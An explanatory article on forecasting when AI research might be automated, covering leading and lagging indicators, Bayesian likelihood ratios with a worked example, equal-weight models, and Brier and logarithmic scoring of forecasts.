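# Forecasting AI milestones with sets of leading and lagging indicators

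## Indicators, milestones and what it means to predict

An indicator is an observable measurement or event that a forecaster uses as evidence about whether or when something else will happen. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) usually read several together as an indicator set, which might include test scores, spending on computing and adoption by businesses. The event they want to predict is the target milestone, and they must define it precisely enough that people can later agree whether it happened.

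A government official in late 2026 might want to know whether AI will automate AI research by the end of 2028. OpenAI has a similar goal, and in *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, it claimed strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The official cannot yet observe the automation of AI research, but she can observe how AI systems score on tests of research engineering, how much AI companies spend on computing, what those companies earn and what happens to employment. She also has some of OpenAI's internal figures. In a November update to *Research acceleration* (2026), the company estimated that its agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step work on their own) completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%.

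The official has to decide how far a doubling in seven months should move her estimate for 2028. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that part of the gain may come from changes in which tasks researchers choose to delegate. The averages also hide wide variation between tasks. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and at 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve finished models. To get from such figures to a probability, the official first has to define the event she is predicting. She would then want to know whether similar figures have tended to move before similar events, how long before, and how often they moved without such an event following.

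### Stating the target

"Automating AI research" can refer to several different events. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) applies the term to any use of AI to carry out parts of the research process, from suggesting hypotheses to running the entire process with teams of artificial researchers. OpenAI's planned AI researcher would work under human supervision. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers research fully automated only when AI also chooses research directions and sets priorities. A forecaster could reasonably say that the loosest version has already happened and that the strictest is unlikely before 2030.

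OpenAI's interim goal shows how the wording of a milestone can determine whether it counts as met. In autumn 2025 the company announced that it wanted an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and in September it declared the goal met, according to its own measurements. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that "can carry out well-defined research tasks" under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The word "can" doesn't specify a success rate. For October, OpenAI put unaided success on four-to-eight-hour tasks at 35%, which is consistent with its definition because the intern works under direction. But a forecaster who had defined the milestone as "completes at least half of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help" would have recorded a miss.

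### Leading, coincident and lagging indicators

Forecasters sort indicators by when they move, using labels from research on business cycles. The encyclopedia entry *Lagging, Leading, And Coincident Indicators* defines leading indicators as those that generally turn before the peaks and troughs of the cycle, coincident indicators as those that turn at about the same time, and lagging indicators as those that turn after recessions and recoveries have begun. The labels also apply to a target such as automated AI research, which would happen at most once and so has no series of peaks and troughs. A leading indicator usually changes before the target does, a coincident indicator changes with it, and a lagging indicator changes afterwards and so confirms it. The lead time is the interval between a leading indicator's signal and the target.

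Each of these labels describes how a measurement relates to a particular target, so the same measurement can lead one target and lag another.

Company revenue lags one AI milestone and may lead another. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models mostly drafted and researchers checked, separates three stages. A capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it. Companies then build it into widely used products and workflows. Finally, it begins to affect productivity, labour markets or national security at a significant scale. Revenue from a new capability arrives mostly in the second stage, when customers pay for products, so it lags the capability. It may lead a change in employment if firms buy AI services before they alter their hiring, though this is a conjecture about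 how firms behave.

The gaps between the stages vary, so it is hard to estimate lead times from history. Sarma and colleagues cite research on American manufacturing in which productivity gains trailed the adoption of electricity by two to four decades. They contrast this with the chatbot ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Neither figure applies directly to automated research, because signing up for a chatbot is a much shallower kind of adoption than reorganising a factory. The stages also explain a common dispute, since a computer scientist who expects artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level) by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 can both be right.

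An indicator for one forecaster can be the target for another. The official wants to predict the automation of AI research, while Sarma and colleagues treat the degree of that automation as the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains in AI capability. Similarly, Chan and colleagues read a fall in the number of human researchers at an AI company both as a sign that automation has already increased and as a warning that fewer people may remain to check the AI systems' work.

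### Predicting, defining and extrapolating

Lists of AI milestones look similar, so readers easily mistake a list that defines an event for one that predicts it.

Economists separate indicators that define an event from indicators that predict it. The Conference Board's *How Are Business Cycles Measured?* (2022) describes a coincident index that combines employment, production, income and sales. This index helps define when the economy is expanding or contracting, and a separate leading index is meant to forecast it. Economists can count how often the leading index is wrong about the coincident one, whereas a definition can be poorly chosen but not wrong in that way.

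An AI milestone with a defining checklist counts as reached when every item on the list is met. Sarma and colleagues describe an example that Dan Hendrycks and co-authors proposed in 2025. It draws on a theory of human cognition from psychology, divides general intelligence into ten domains such as reasoning and memory, and gives each AI system a percentage score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5's score does not mean that AGI is 57% likely or that 57% of the time needed to reach it has passed. Sarma and colleagues point out that a system ahead of humans in 80% of domains may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what remains in the last 20%.

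The items on a predicting checklist are evidence about a separate event. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on its July 2025 workshop, includes several such items for the automation of AI research. One group consists of broad abilities that participants thought were likely prerequisites: completing tasks that take people months, handling "messy" tasks with vague specifications and no easy measure of success, and learning new facts and skills on the job. If one of these abilities is missing, high automation is probably not close, but its presence only removes a reason for doubt and gives little information about the date.

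The workshop also produced a ladder of research tasks in rough order of difficulty, with engineering at the bottom, followed by conducting experiments, proposing ideas, and finally strategy and leadership. Progress on the lower rungs helps predict full automation, while reaching the top rung comes close to defining it, because full automation requires AI to perform those tasks too. CSET warns that evidence about the upper rungs may appear only shortly before full automation. The checklist items most closely tied to the milestone therefore tend to give the least warning. CSET's partial remedy is to measure how long AI takes to move from each rung to the next and use that pace as evidence about the last one. This helps only if the rungs are comparably spaced, and nobody knows whether they are.

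Extending a trend line to a date is a different exercise from either kind of checklist. The usual candidate is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks it, and CSET considers the series unusually helpful for medium-term forecasts because it has risen along a fairly steady line. If the horizon now is *h*, the horizon that the target requires is *H*, and the horizon doubles every *D* months, then the waiting time is

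*T* = *D* × log₂(*H* / *h*).

Suppose the horizon is 16 working hours at the end of 2026 and automated research requires a horizon of three months of work, or about 500 hours. The horizon must then double about five times. At four months per doubling, it reaches the threshold in 20 months, in the second half of 2028. At seven months per doubling, the pace that Sarma and colleagues cite for the period since 2019, it takes 35 months, until late 2029. If automated research instead requires a year of work, or about 2,000 hours, the horizon must double about seven times, and the dates become spring 2029 and early 2031.

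Only one of the four dates falls before the official's deadline. The data inform the values of *h* and *D* but not *H*, which comes from an argument about what research involves. A horizon at 50% success may also be the wrong measure for work that has to be reliable. The calculation gives a date but no probability. A trend line can serve as one indicator in a set, but the forecaster still has to say how confident she is that the trend will continue and that the threshold is right.

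### Four classes of AI indicator

The official can use four classes of measurement. The orderings in the table are expectations about how AI develops and spreads, and any of them could be wrong.

| Class | Examples | Relative to automated AI research | Relative to a change in employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Computing power, investment | Leads | Leads |
| Capabilities | Test scores, task length | Leads | Leads |
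| Use inside AI companies | Tasks that agents complete, researchers' time, headcount | Leads at first, then coincides | Probably leads |
| Effects on the economy | Revenue, productivity, jobs | Mostly lags | Revenue may lead; job figures coincide |

**Inputs** are comparatively easy to observe, and they change early. Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power and capital investment as highly robust signals. Their rating measures how consistent and independent a signal is, and they state that it does not measure how accurately the signal predicts dates. Computing power is necessary but not sufficient for capability. Investment partly reflects what the industry believes about near-term progress, and investors can be caught in a bubble.

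CSET argues for using test scores, which measure **capabilities**, as leading indicators because "capabilities precede adoption". A system has to be able to do a job before anyone can rely on it for that job. But Chan and colleagues note that existing tests leave out much of what makes research hard, such as ambiguous objectives and coordination across projects, so scores can show automation getting closer without showing how far away it is. Tests also become less informative as models improve. On MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, near the level of human experts. Later models scored in the high 80s, so close together that the test could barely distinguish them.

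**Use inside AI companies** is closer to the official's target. The 14 metrics that Chan and colleagues propose include how researchers spend their time, AI's role in high-stakes decisions, the actions AI systems may take without human approval, and the share of research spending that goes to computing instead of people. OpenAI's November figures belong here, as does some less tidy evidence that Infobae reported. For the model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited every central idea to people. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. This hints at movement on the rung for ideas on CSET's ladder, which success rates on short tasks would not reveal, but the evidence is a handful of recollections from the company's own employees. Most data in this class are private, and companies choose what to release.

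Even good internal figures can mislead a forecaster who treats activity as progress. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than its measures of agent use, because research has many possible bottlenecks. For example, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October at list prices, 62% more than in September. This shows that researchers want the tools, but not how much sooner the next model will arrive.

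**Effects on the economy** matter most to the public but will probably appear too late to help with this question. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues found improvements in some workers' productivity but no visible effect in aggregate statistics. CSET raises the possibility that AI companies could automate their own research well before large effects appear elsewhere, if the resulting systems need costly data or slow trial and error to work in other fields. In that case, flat employment figures in 2028 would be almost no evidence against the milestone. A labour ministry would sort the same table differently, because the change in employment is what it wants to predict.

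### No arrival to test against

A "leading" indicator is one that usually moves first, which can only be established from a number of past cases. There have been enough recessions to do this, but AGI has no agreed date of arrival, and forecasters do not even agree on what would count as AGI. Sarma and colleagues conclude that nobody has a track record on the question. Forecasters who do well on short-term, well-specified questions may do badly on a distant and vague one, and there are no data to check this. They cite an older analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines, which could not distinguish experts' predictions from those of non-experts or from earlier predictions that had failed.

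More data may not settle the matter either. Participants at the CSET workshop fell into two camps, one expecting rapid progress to extremely capable systems and the other expecting a plateau, and each could interpret the same evidence to fit its view. When models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, those expecting a plateau saw a limit on general intelligence, while those expecting rapid progress blamed poor software tools that someone would soon fix. Successes could mean that progress was accelerating or that the easy tasks were being solved first. An indicator can help decide between two such views only if the people who hold them commit beforehand to different predictions about it.

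Evidence on indicator sets therefore has to come from areas where outcomes can be observed. Economics and politics have repeated outcomes, so researchers can measure how often indicator sets give warning, how often they raise false alarms and how they fail when conditions change. These results cannot show that any AI indicator works. Researchers can use smaller AI milestones, such as a score on a named test by a named date, to check whether people who published checklists in advance were right, but checkable milestones tend to be narrower than the ones people care about. Historical AI measurements can show which series moved first, but they cover few years and a single run of history. Researchers can also ask experts which observations would change their minds. The answers show what those experts find informative, which is useful even where nobody can yet tell whether they are right. Where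 surveys, prediction markets and asset prices address the same resolved questions as an indicator set, the set has to improve on their forecasts to be worth building.

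## How a list of indicators becomes a probability

Suppose that early in 2026 the official gave a 20% chance that AI research would be automated in 2027 or 2028. She also listed four signs to look for by the end of 2026, and estimated how likely each was to appear if automation was coming in those years and if it was not. By December, three of the four had appeared. All the numbers in this example are invented.

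| Sign | Probability if the target is coming | Probability if it is not | Appeared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system passes a test of research engineering | 0.9 | 0.5 | Yes |
| An AI system reproduces the results of a set of published papers | 0.7 | 0.35 | Yes |
| The time horizon passes a stated length | 0.6 | 0.2 | Yes |
| A leading AI company cuts its number of human researchers | 0.5 | 0.25 | No |

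Forecasters combine indicators in four main ways. They count the indicators that have appeared, weight them by how well each predicted past outcomes, raise an alarm when a measurement crosses a threshold, or start with a probability and revise it after checking each indicator.

### Counting with equal weights

A plain count of the official's list gives three out of four. If her indicators were measurements instead of yes-or-no signs, she would have to reverse some of them before adding, so that a higher value always pointed towards the target. She would also have to standardise each one, by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, or an indicator in billions of dollars would outweigh one that runs from 0 to 100.

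In 1979, the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that this crude method can do as well as more careful ones. He called a linear model "proper" if a statistical procedure chooses its weights to fit the outcome as closely as possible. An "improper" model gets its weights another way, such as by intuition, at random or by setting them all equal. In one comparison, researchers used ten measures, including test scores and peer ratings, to predict the first-year grades of 90 psychology students in Illinois. An equally weighted sum correlated 0.60 with the grades. Fitted weights reached 0.69 on the data used to fit them but only 0.57 in cross-validation, which tests weights on cases left out of the fitting. For 111 students in Oregon, with three measures, the correlation was 0.48 with equal weights and 0.38 with fitted weights in cross-validation.

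Fitted weights do worse than equal weights in small samples because the procedure fits chance patterns along with real relationships. With enough data, the chance patterns average out. In a study of 861 psychiatric patients, each with 11 scores from a personality test, predictions from fitted weights had a correlation of 0.46 with the later diagnosis, compared with 0.34 for equal weights. Dawes estimated that fitted weights can need as many as 15 or 20 observations per predictor to do better than equal weights. By that rule, the official would need 60 to 80 past cases for her four indicators, and she has none.

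The exact weights also matter much less than choosing relevant variables and getting their direction right. Even if *X* and *Y* are unrelated, the sums *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y* correlate at 0.80, and the correlation is higher if *X* and *Y* are themselves correlated. Dawes thought experts are good at choosing variables and judging their direction but bad at combining the information, which arithmetic can do for them.

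Dawes's correlations measure how well a score ranks cases, and he defended that measure because most social decisions involve picking the best of several options. But the official has a single case and wants to know how likely the target is. She can turn her three out of four into a probability only if she knows how often the target followed such a count in the past, or if she assumes something about how much evidence each sign provides.

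### Weights and thresholds from past cases

When there are many past outcomes, a forecaster can use logistic regression, which fits a weight to each indicator and returns a probability. Election forecasters have more past outcomes than AI forecasters do, and even they gain little from fitting weights. Graefe, Green and Armstrong (2016) replaced the fitted weights in published election models with equal ones and reduced the error by 10%. Combining all the variables from the different models into equally weighted indexes reduced the error by 26% on average, so the larger gain came from using more information. In *Improving forecasts using equally weighted predictors*, Graefe (2015) also found little value in fitted weights when data are few and noisy. Equal-weight versions of nine American election models had smaller errors than the originals in six cases, and 5% smaller errors on average.

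Combining whole forecasts, like combining indicators, requires choosing how much weight to give each one. In *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024), estimated weights beat equal weights in simulations but brought no clear or consistent benefit on real economic data.

A forecaster with no outcome data could fit the weights to an expert's judgements and then use the formula in place of the expert. In all five comparisons that Dawes lists, the formula did better than the experts it imitated. But weights chosen at random, except for their signs, which were fixed in advance, did about as well on average. The gain therefore seems to come mainly from applying one rule consistently, and little of it from the expert's particular weights.

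A threshold turns a measurement into a signal that is either on or off. Pherson Associates' *Indicators* (2012), a set of training slides for intelligence analysts, includes a chart of foreign-currency reserves with a line marked as the warning threshold. Economists who forecast currency crises choose such lines by looking at what happened before earlier crises. A stricter threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more events.

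A threshold also discards information. With a threshold of 50%, success rates of 49% and 51% give opposite signals, while 51% and 90% give the same one. Analysts can keep more of this information by using several levels. A chart from the same slides, on political instability in Zambia in the mid-1980s, shows the level of concern for each indicator every quarter, from negligible to strong.

Another difficulty is that most AI measurements rise over time. A series that climbs every year will eventually cross any fixed threshold, whether or not the target is near. Most of the information is in the date of the crossing, so the official was right to give her signs a deadline.

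### Likelihood ratios, in words and numbers

Bayesian updating starts from a probability and revises it as evidence arrives. Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, a 1972 article by an analyst at the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), writes the rule as

*R* = *P* × *L*.

*P* is the odds before the evidence and *R* is the odds after it. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a 20% chance means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. *L* is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the observation if the target is coming divided by its probability if the target is not. In Zlotnick's example, foreign troops move to a border. If an analyst judges the move twice as probable before a war as otherwise, *L* is 2 and the odds of war double.

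Intelligence analysts can make the same comparison without numbers by using the Indicators Validator, a technique associated with Richards Heuer and Randolph Pherson. As Pherson Associates describe it, analysts draw a grid with mutually exclusive scenarios across the top and possible indicators down the side. They rate how likely each indicator is to appear in each scenario, on a five-step scale from "highly likely" to "highly unlikely". They then move the indicators that best separate the scenarios to the top and drop those with few "unlikely" ratings, because an indicator that would appear in every scenario doesn't help distinguish between them.

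Each row of the grid expresses a likelihood ratio in words. If "highly likely" means 90% and "highly unlikely" means 10%, seeing a sign that is highly likely with the target and highly unlikely without it multiplies the target's odds by nine. A sign that is highly likely either way leaves the odds unchanged. The ratings need regular review, since Pherson Associates warn that targets learn which indicators analysts are watching and adapt. AI companies can similarly train models on tasks that resemble a well-known test. A high score then becomes more likely even without the target, so its likelihood ratio falls.

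The ratings also depend on how clearly the analysts define their scenarios. In the early 1960s, for *A Study in Indications Methodology*, Ramsey and Boerner had five specialists score 28 possible signs of Soviet hostility against seven hypotheses, ranging from surprise attack to diplomatic crisis. The specialists agreed closely on many signs. Some of their disagreements arose because they understood the hypotheses differently, and these shrank once they settled the definitions. In a closer analysis of eight of the signs, limited war and guerrilla war had such similar scores that the signs were little help in telling them apart. "Automating AI research" is at least as vague as "limited war", and two people who mean different things by it will give different likelihood ratios for the same sign.

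The official can now do her calculation. Passing the engineering test has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. Reproducing the papers has a ratio of 2 and the time horizon a ratio of 3. No company cut its researchers, so she compares the probabilities of *not* seeing a cut, which are 0.5 with the target and 0.75 without it, a ratio of about 0.67. If the signs are independent, she multiplies:

0.25 × 1.8 × 2 × 3 × 0.67 ≈ 1.8.

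Odds of 1.8 are a probability of 1.8/2.8, or about 64%.

Counting the signs is the same calculation with every sign given equal weight. If each sign doubled the odds when it appeared and halved them when it didn't, seeing three of the four would raise the official's probability from 20% to 50%. The starting probability matters a great deal in either version. A colleague who weighed the four signs exactly as the official did but started at 5% would end at 27%.

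The CIA tried the method on a current question in 1969, when some intelligence officers expected the Soviet Union to attack China. Fisk reports in *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* that six analysts began with probabilities between 20% and 85% for an attack by the end of September. Each week they listed the events that had influenced them and estimated how probable each event was with and without a coming attack. They also gave an intuitive overall probability, as they would have done anyway. No attack came, and for five of the six analysts, the Bayesian probabilities calculated from their weekly estimates had stayed below the intuitive ones.

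This is weak evidence that Bayesian updating forecasts better, because there was only one outcome and any method that produced lower numbers would have looked good. Fisk makes a more convincing case for the method as a way to record analysts' judgments. When the Soviet premier visited Peking that September, one analyst treated the visit as irrelevant and another as a strong sign against war, and the written estimates let everyone see where they disagreed. Later CIA analysts were less satisfied with the technique in their study of the Middle East, which *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* describes as their most complex.

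### Indicators that measure the same skill

The official's 64% depends on her assumption that the signs are independent once one knows whether the target is coming. Three of them concern what AI systems can do. Suppose that they are really three bars at different heights for a single skill, and that the time horizon is the highest bar. Any system that clears it will also clear the other two, so passing the engineering test and reproducing the papers add nothing. Only the ratio of 3 counts, along with the 0.67 for the missing job cuts:

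0.25 × 3 × 0.67 ≈ 0.5.

Odds of 0.5 are a probability of about 33%. Nearly half of her earlier forecast came from counting one skill three times.

The truth may lie in between. The official can take the capability signs in order and ask how much each adds to those she has already considered. She keeps the ratio of 3 for the time horizon. Given that sign, she might put the probability that AI systems would reproduce the papers at 0.85 if the target is coming and 0.7 if it is not, a ratio of only 1.2. Given both signs, the probabilities of passing the engineering test might be 0.98 and 0.92, which hardly changes the odds. These figures would give her a probability of about 39%. Fisk describes a simpler remedy, merging duplicates. In his example, if one analyst lists a Soviet diplomatic probe of American reactions and another lists the same event as a war-related contact between the two governments,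 the combined list includes it only once.

AI models that score well on one test tend to score well on others. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) examined 96 model configurations (each a model at a given reasoning setting) that all had scores on the same 12 tests, ranging from academic knowledge to paid professional work. Every pair of tests correlated positively, the average rank correlation was 0.79, and a single component accounted for 79% of the variation in scores. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 in its own collection, where tests from different categories, such as maths and coding, correlated almost as strongly (0.68) as tests from the same category (0.79). In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), one component explained 90% of the variation across five tests, though for only 19 models.

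Some of this agreement arises because newer models tend to do better on everything. Epoch AI cautions that this will make tests covering many years of models rank them alike. Zhu found that release date accounted for about half of the variation in the leading factor, and that removing the date trend reduced that factor's share of the common variation from about 75% to 60%. This affects forecasters because they follow the tests over time and therefore see mostly the shared rise.

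The tests do differ, however. When Zhu predicted the scores on each test from the other 11, using several factors was slightly more accurate than using one, although some prediction methods gave the opposite result. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) mentions a second component, nicknamed "Claudiness" after Anthropic's Claude models, which combines strong coding with weak vision and maths. A forecaster whose target depends mainly on coding might want to track this component separately.

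These correlations measure how test scores vary together across models. The official can't get a correction factor from them, because she needs to know how her indicators correlate if the target is coming and if it is not. Given these correlations, a sensible default is to combine the tests into one capability indicator with one likelihood ratio, and to look for other evidence in spending, use inside AI companies and effects on the economy. Even these classes of evidence are not fully independent, since impressive test scores attract investment.

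When indicators are highly correlated, the choice of weights matters little if a forecaster is using a weighted count only to rank cases. For example, if *X* and *Y* correlate at 0.79, then *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y* correlate at 0.97. But in a Bayesian calculation, the same correlation makes her overconfident if she multiplies the likelihood ratios as though the indicators were independent.

Signs can also overlap because there are several ways the target event can fail to happen. Zlotnick describes a large country that threatens a small neighbour and then moves troops to the border. By then, earlier events have ruled out that it means no harm, and the remaining alternative to invasion is extreme pressure short of it. Troop movements are almost as likely if the country is only applying pressure, so they barely change the odds of invasion.

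The official has the same problem with near misses. Suppose her 80% against the target consists of 30% for arrival soon after 2028 and 50% for arrival much later or never. Her figure of 0.2 for the time horizon could be a weighted average of 0.45 in the near-miss case and 0.05 in the other. Once the time horizon passes its mark, a near miss becomes the main alternative to the target, so another sign with the same probabilities would multiply the odds by about 1.5 instead of 3.

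### Signs that do not appear

A missing sign is evidence to the extent that the target would have produced it. Its likelihood ratio is

(1 − *p*) / (1 − *q*),

where *p* is the probability of the sign if the target is coming and *q* its probability if it is not. In the version of the example where the three capability signs count as one, the absence of job cuts lowers the official's forecast from 43% to 33%. The effect is modest because she thought cuts no more than an even chance even if the target was coming.

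The absence of a sign can be stronger evidence than its presence. Of the three signs that appeared, passing the engineering test had the lowest ratio, 1.8. If no system had passed, the ratio would have been 0.1/0.5, which would have cut the official's odds to a fifth. The broad prerequisites that CSET's workshop listed, such as learning new skills on the job, work this way. An analyst who followed the Indicators Validator's elimination rule mechanically might drop the engineering test, since it isn't rated "unlikely" under either scenario. Pherson Associates partly guard against this by having analysts note which indicators are necessary and which are "nice to have".

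The official must also distinguish a sign that did not appear from one she could not see. In 1969 the Soviet Union had not called up its reserves, and Fisk uses this as an example of evidence that could lower an analyst's estimate of the chance of an attack. The inference works only if a call-up would have come before an attack and American intelligence would have noticed it. AI companies keep most of their internal figures private, so the absence of reports that a company has cut its research staff may be only weak evidence that it hasn't.

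### From whether to when

A probability for one deadline does not say how the chances are spread over other dates. For that, the official can use a yearly probability, which is the chance that the target arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before. Statisticians call it a hazard rate. If it stays at *h* every year, the chance that the target arrives within *n* years is

1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ.

At the end of 2026, the official has two years left before her deadline. If the yearly probability never changes, her three forecasts imply the following.

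| Forecast | Chance by the end of 2028 | Yearly probability | Date by which arrival is an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the signs | 20% | 11% | Early 2033 |
| Capability signs counted once | 33% | 18% | Mid-2030 |
| All signs independent | 64% | 40% | Spring 2028 |

The constant rate is only a convenience, and the official can adjust each year's probability separately. She converts it to odds and multiplies by a likelihood ratio, which now compares how likely the evidence is if the target arrives that year with how likely it is if the target doesn't. A sign with a ratio of 2 would raise a year's probability from 11% to about 19%, and a missing sign with a ratio of 0.67 would lower it from 11% to about 7%. The adjustments should reflect how far ahead of the target each sign tends to appear. A sign that usually comes a year or two before the target should raise the probabilities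 for 2027 and 2028 and leave 2032 roughly unchanged, while construction of data centres due to open in 2029 should mainly raise the probabilities for later years.

Data centres also differ from test scores because they help cause the target. Zlotnick found such causal evidence awkward for Bayesian updating. In 1962 President Kennedy warned the Soviet Union not to place missiles in Cuba. An analyst applying Bayes' rule mechanically might reason that Kennedy was more likely to issue warnings if missiles were on their way, and so raise the odds of missiles, even though the warnings were meant to lower them. A law restricting automated AI research could mislead a forecaster in the same way. Zlotnick advised judging the effect directly, by imagining even odds before the evidence and estimating what they would be after it.

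The forecast changes with time even when no new sign appears. If the official's yearly probability is 18% and 2027 passes without the target being reached, her probability that it will be reached by the end of 2028 falls from 33% to 18%, because only one year remains. Old evidence may also become less reliable. Zlotnick noted this about government assurances, since governments reconsider their decisions. A year in which the target isn't reached is also evidence about the yearly probability. If she had considered yearly probabilities of 40% and 5% equally likely, such a year would lower her confidence in the 40% figure from 50% to 39%.

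## How indicator-based forecasts are scored

At the start of 2029, the official can check whether the milestone arrived by her deadline. She had put the chance at 33% or 64%, depending on how she treated the overlap between her signs. A scoring rule turns a forecast and its outcome into a penalty. She can learn little from one penalty, since a 33% event happens a third of the time, but she can average the penalties over many forecasts and compare her average with other people's.

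### Scores for probabilities

The Brier score of a single forecast is

(*p* − *y*)²,

where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If the milestone fails to arrive, a forecast of 64% scores 0.64², or 0.41, and a forecast of 33% scores 0.11. If it arrives, the scores are 0.13 and 0.45. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25 whatever happens.

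The logarithmic score uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

−[*y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)].

If the milestone does not arrive, the 64% forecast scores −ln 0.36, or 1.02, because it implied a 36% chance of that outcome. The 33% forecast scores −ln 0.67, or 0.40.

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most in how they penalize confident mistakes. A forecaster who gives 1% to an event that then happens gets a Brier score of 0.98. At 0.01% the score is barely worse, because it can never exceed 1. The same change in probability raises the logarithmic score from 4.6 to 9.2. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) points out that the logarithmic score is infinite for a forecaster who was certain and wrong.

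Under both rules, forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. Suppose the official believes the probability is *q* but reports *p*. Her expected Brier score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

Her report affects only the last term, which is zero when *p* equals *q*. She can lower the other term only by learning something that moves *q* closer to 0 or 1. The expected logarithmic score is also lowest only when *p* equals *q*. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) classes both scores as "strictly proper", the term for rules with this property.

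Some natural alternatives do not give forecasters a reason to report exactly what they believe. If the penalty were the distance between the forecast *p* and the outcome *y*, an official who believed 33% would expect a penalty of 0.44 for reporting 33% but only 0.33 for reporting zero, so she would have a reason to exaggerate. Accuracy, the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%, does not reward exaggeration, but it does not reward precision either. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains that accuracy scores any two forecasts on the same side of 50% identically, even 51% and 99%.

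### Calibration, discrimination and skill

A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, events she gives about a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. A forecaster can have either without the other.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated but has no idea who will win. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and about 0.5% to each of the rest. Her calibration is worse, because one in five of her 10% forecasts came true, but her forecasts are more useful. She also has the better Brier score, about 0.85 summed over all 100 cardinals, compared with 0.99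 for the first forecaster.

Average Brier scores are hard to compare across sets of questions. If events of some kind happen a fraction *b* of the time (their base rate), a forecaster who always states the base rate expects a score of *b*(1 − *b*). That is 0.25 for coin tosses and 0.0475 for events with a 5% chance. Paleka and colleagues imagine a set with 50 questions of each kind. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly and gives 50% on every coin toss averages about 0.125. Another who states only the base rate for the rare events but lowers her score on the coin tosses to 0.15 averages about 0.1, so she appears to be the better forecaster.

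Forecasters therefore report skill, which is the improvement over a baseline that anyone could have used:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's score / baseline's score).

The choice of baseline matters a great deal for AI, where most measurements rise. In an invented example, a forecaster uses an indicator set to answer 20 questions on whether test scores will pass stated levels within a year, and her Brier score averages 0.12. Her skill is 52% against a baseline of always saying 50%. But if extending each test's past trend would have scored 0.11, her skill against that baseline is −9%, and she would have done better to use the trends instead of the indicators. A base rate is the natural baseline for events that recur, such as recessions, but the trend is fairer for a series that climbs every year.

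### Hits, misses and false alarms

Some indicator sets give an alarm instead of a probability. In a hypothetical 40-year record, an indicator is either on or off at the start of each year, and the event it should predict happens in four of those years.

| | Event that year | No event that year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 3 hits | 6 false alarms | 9 |
| No alarm | 1 miss | 30 correct silences | 31 |
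| Total | 4 | 36 | 40 |

The indicator signaled three of the four events, a hit rate of 75%, but only three of its nine alarms were correct. It was right in 33 of the 40 years, an accuracy of 82.5%. A forecaster who never raised an alarm would have been right in 36 of them, or 90%.

The indicator is still informative. An alarm came before 75% of the events and in 17% of the quiet years, so its likelihood ratio is 4.5. An alarm raises the probability of an event that year from 10% to 33%, and no alarm lowers it to about 3%. A forecaster who stated those probabilities would have averaged a Brier score of 0.074, compared with 0.090 for always saying 10%. That is a skill score of about 18%, although this overstates her skill because the probabilities come from the same 40 years used to score them. Accuracy is a poor measure of the indicator's value because it counts a missed event the same as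 a false alarm, and because correct silences make up most of the score when events are rare.

The same thing happened with real forecasts in 1884, when Sergeant John Finley began predicting tornadoes in the United States. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research centre, lists 2,803 forecasts. Finley predicted a tornado 100 times and was right 28 times. He missed 23 of the 51 tornadoes. His accuracy was 96.6%, but a critic pointed out that always predicting "no tornado" would have achieved 98.2%. Yet a tornado followed 28% of his warnings, compared with fewer than 2% of all his forecasts.

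Whether such warnings are worth issuing depends on how much harm false alarms do. According to NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, General William Hazen ended the tornado forecasts in 1887 in the belief that a prediction would eventually do more harm than the tornado itself.

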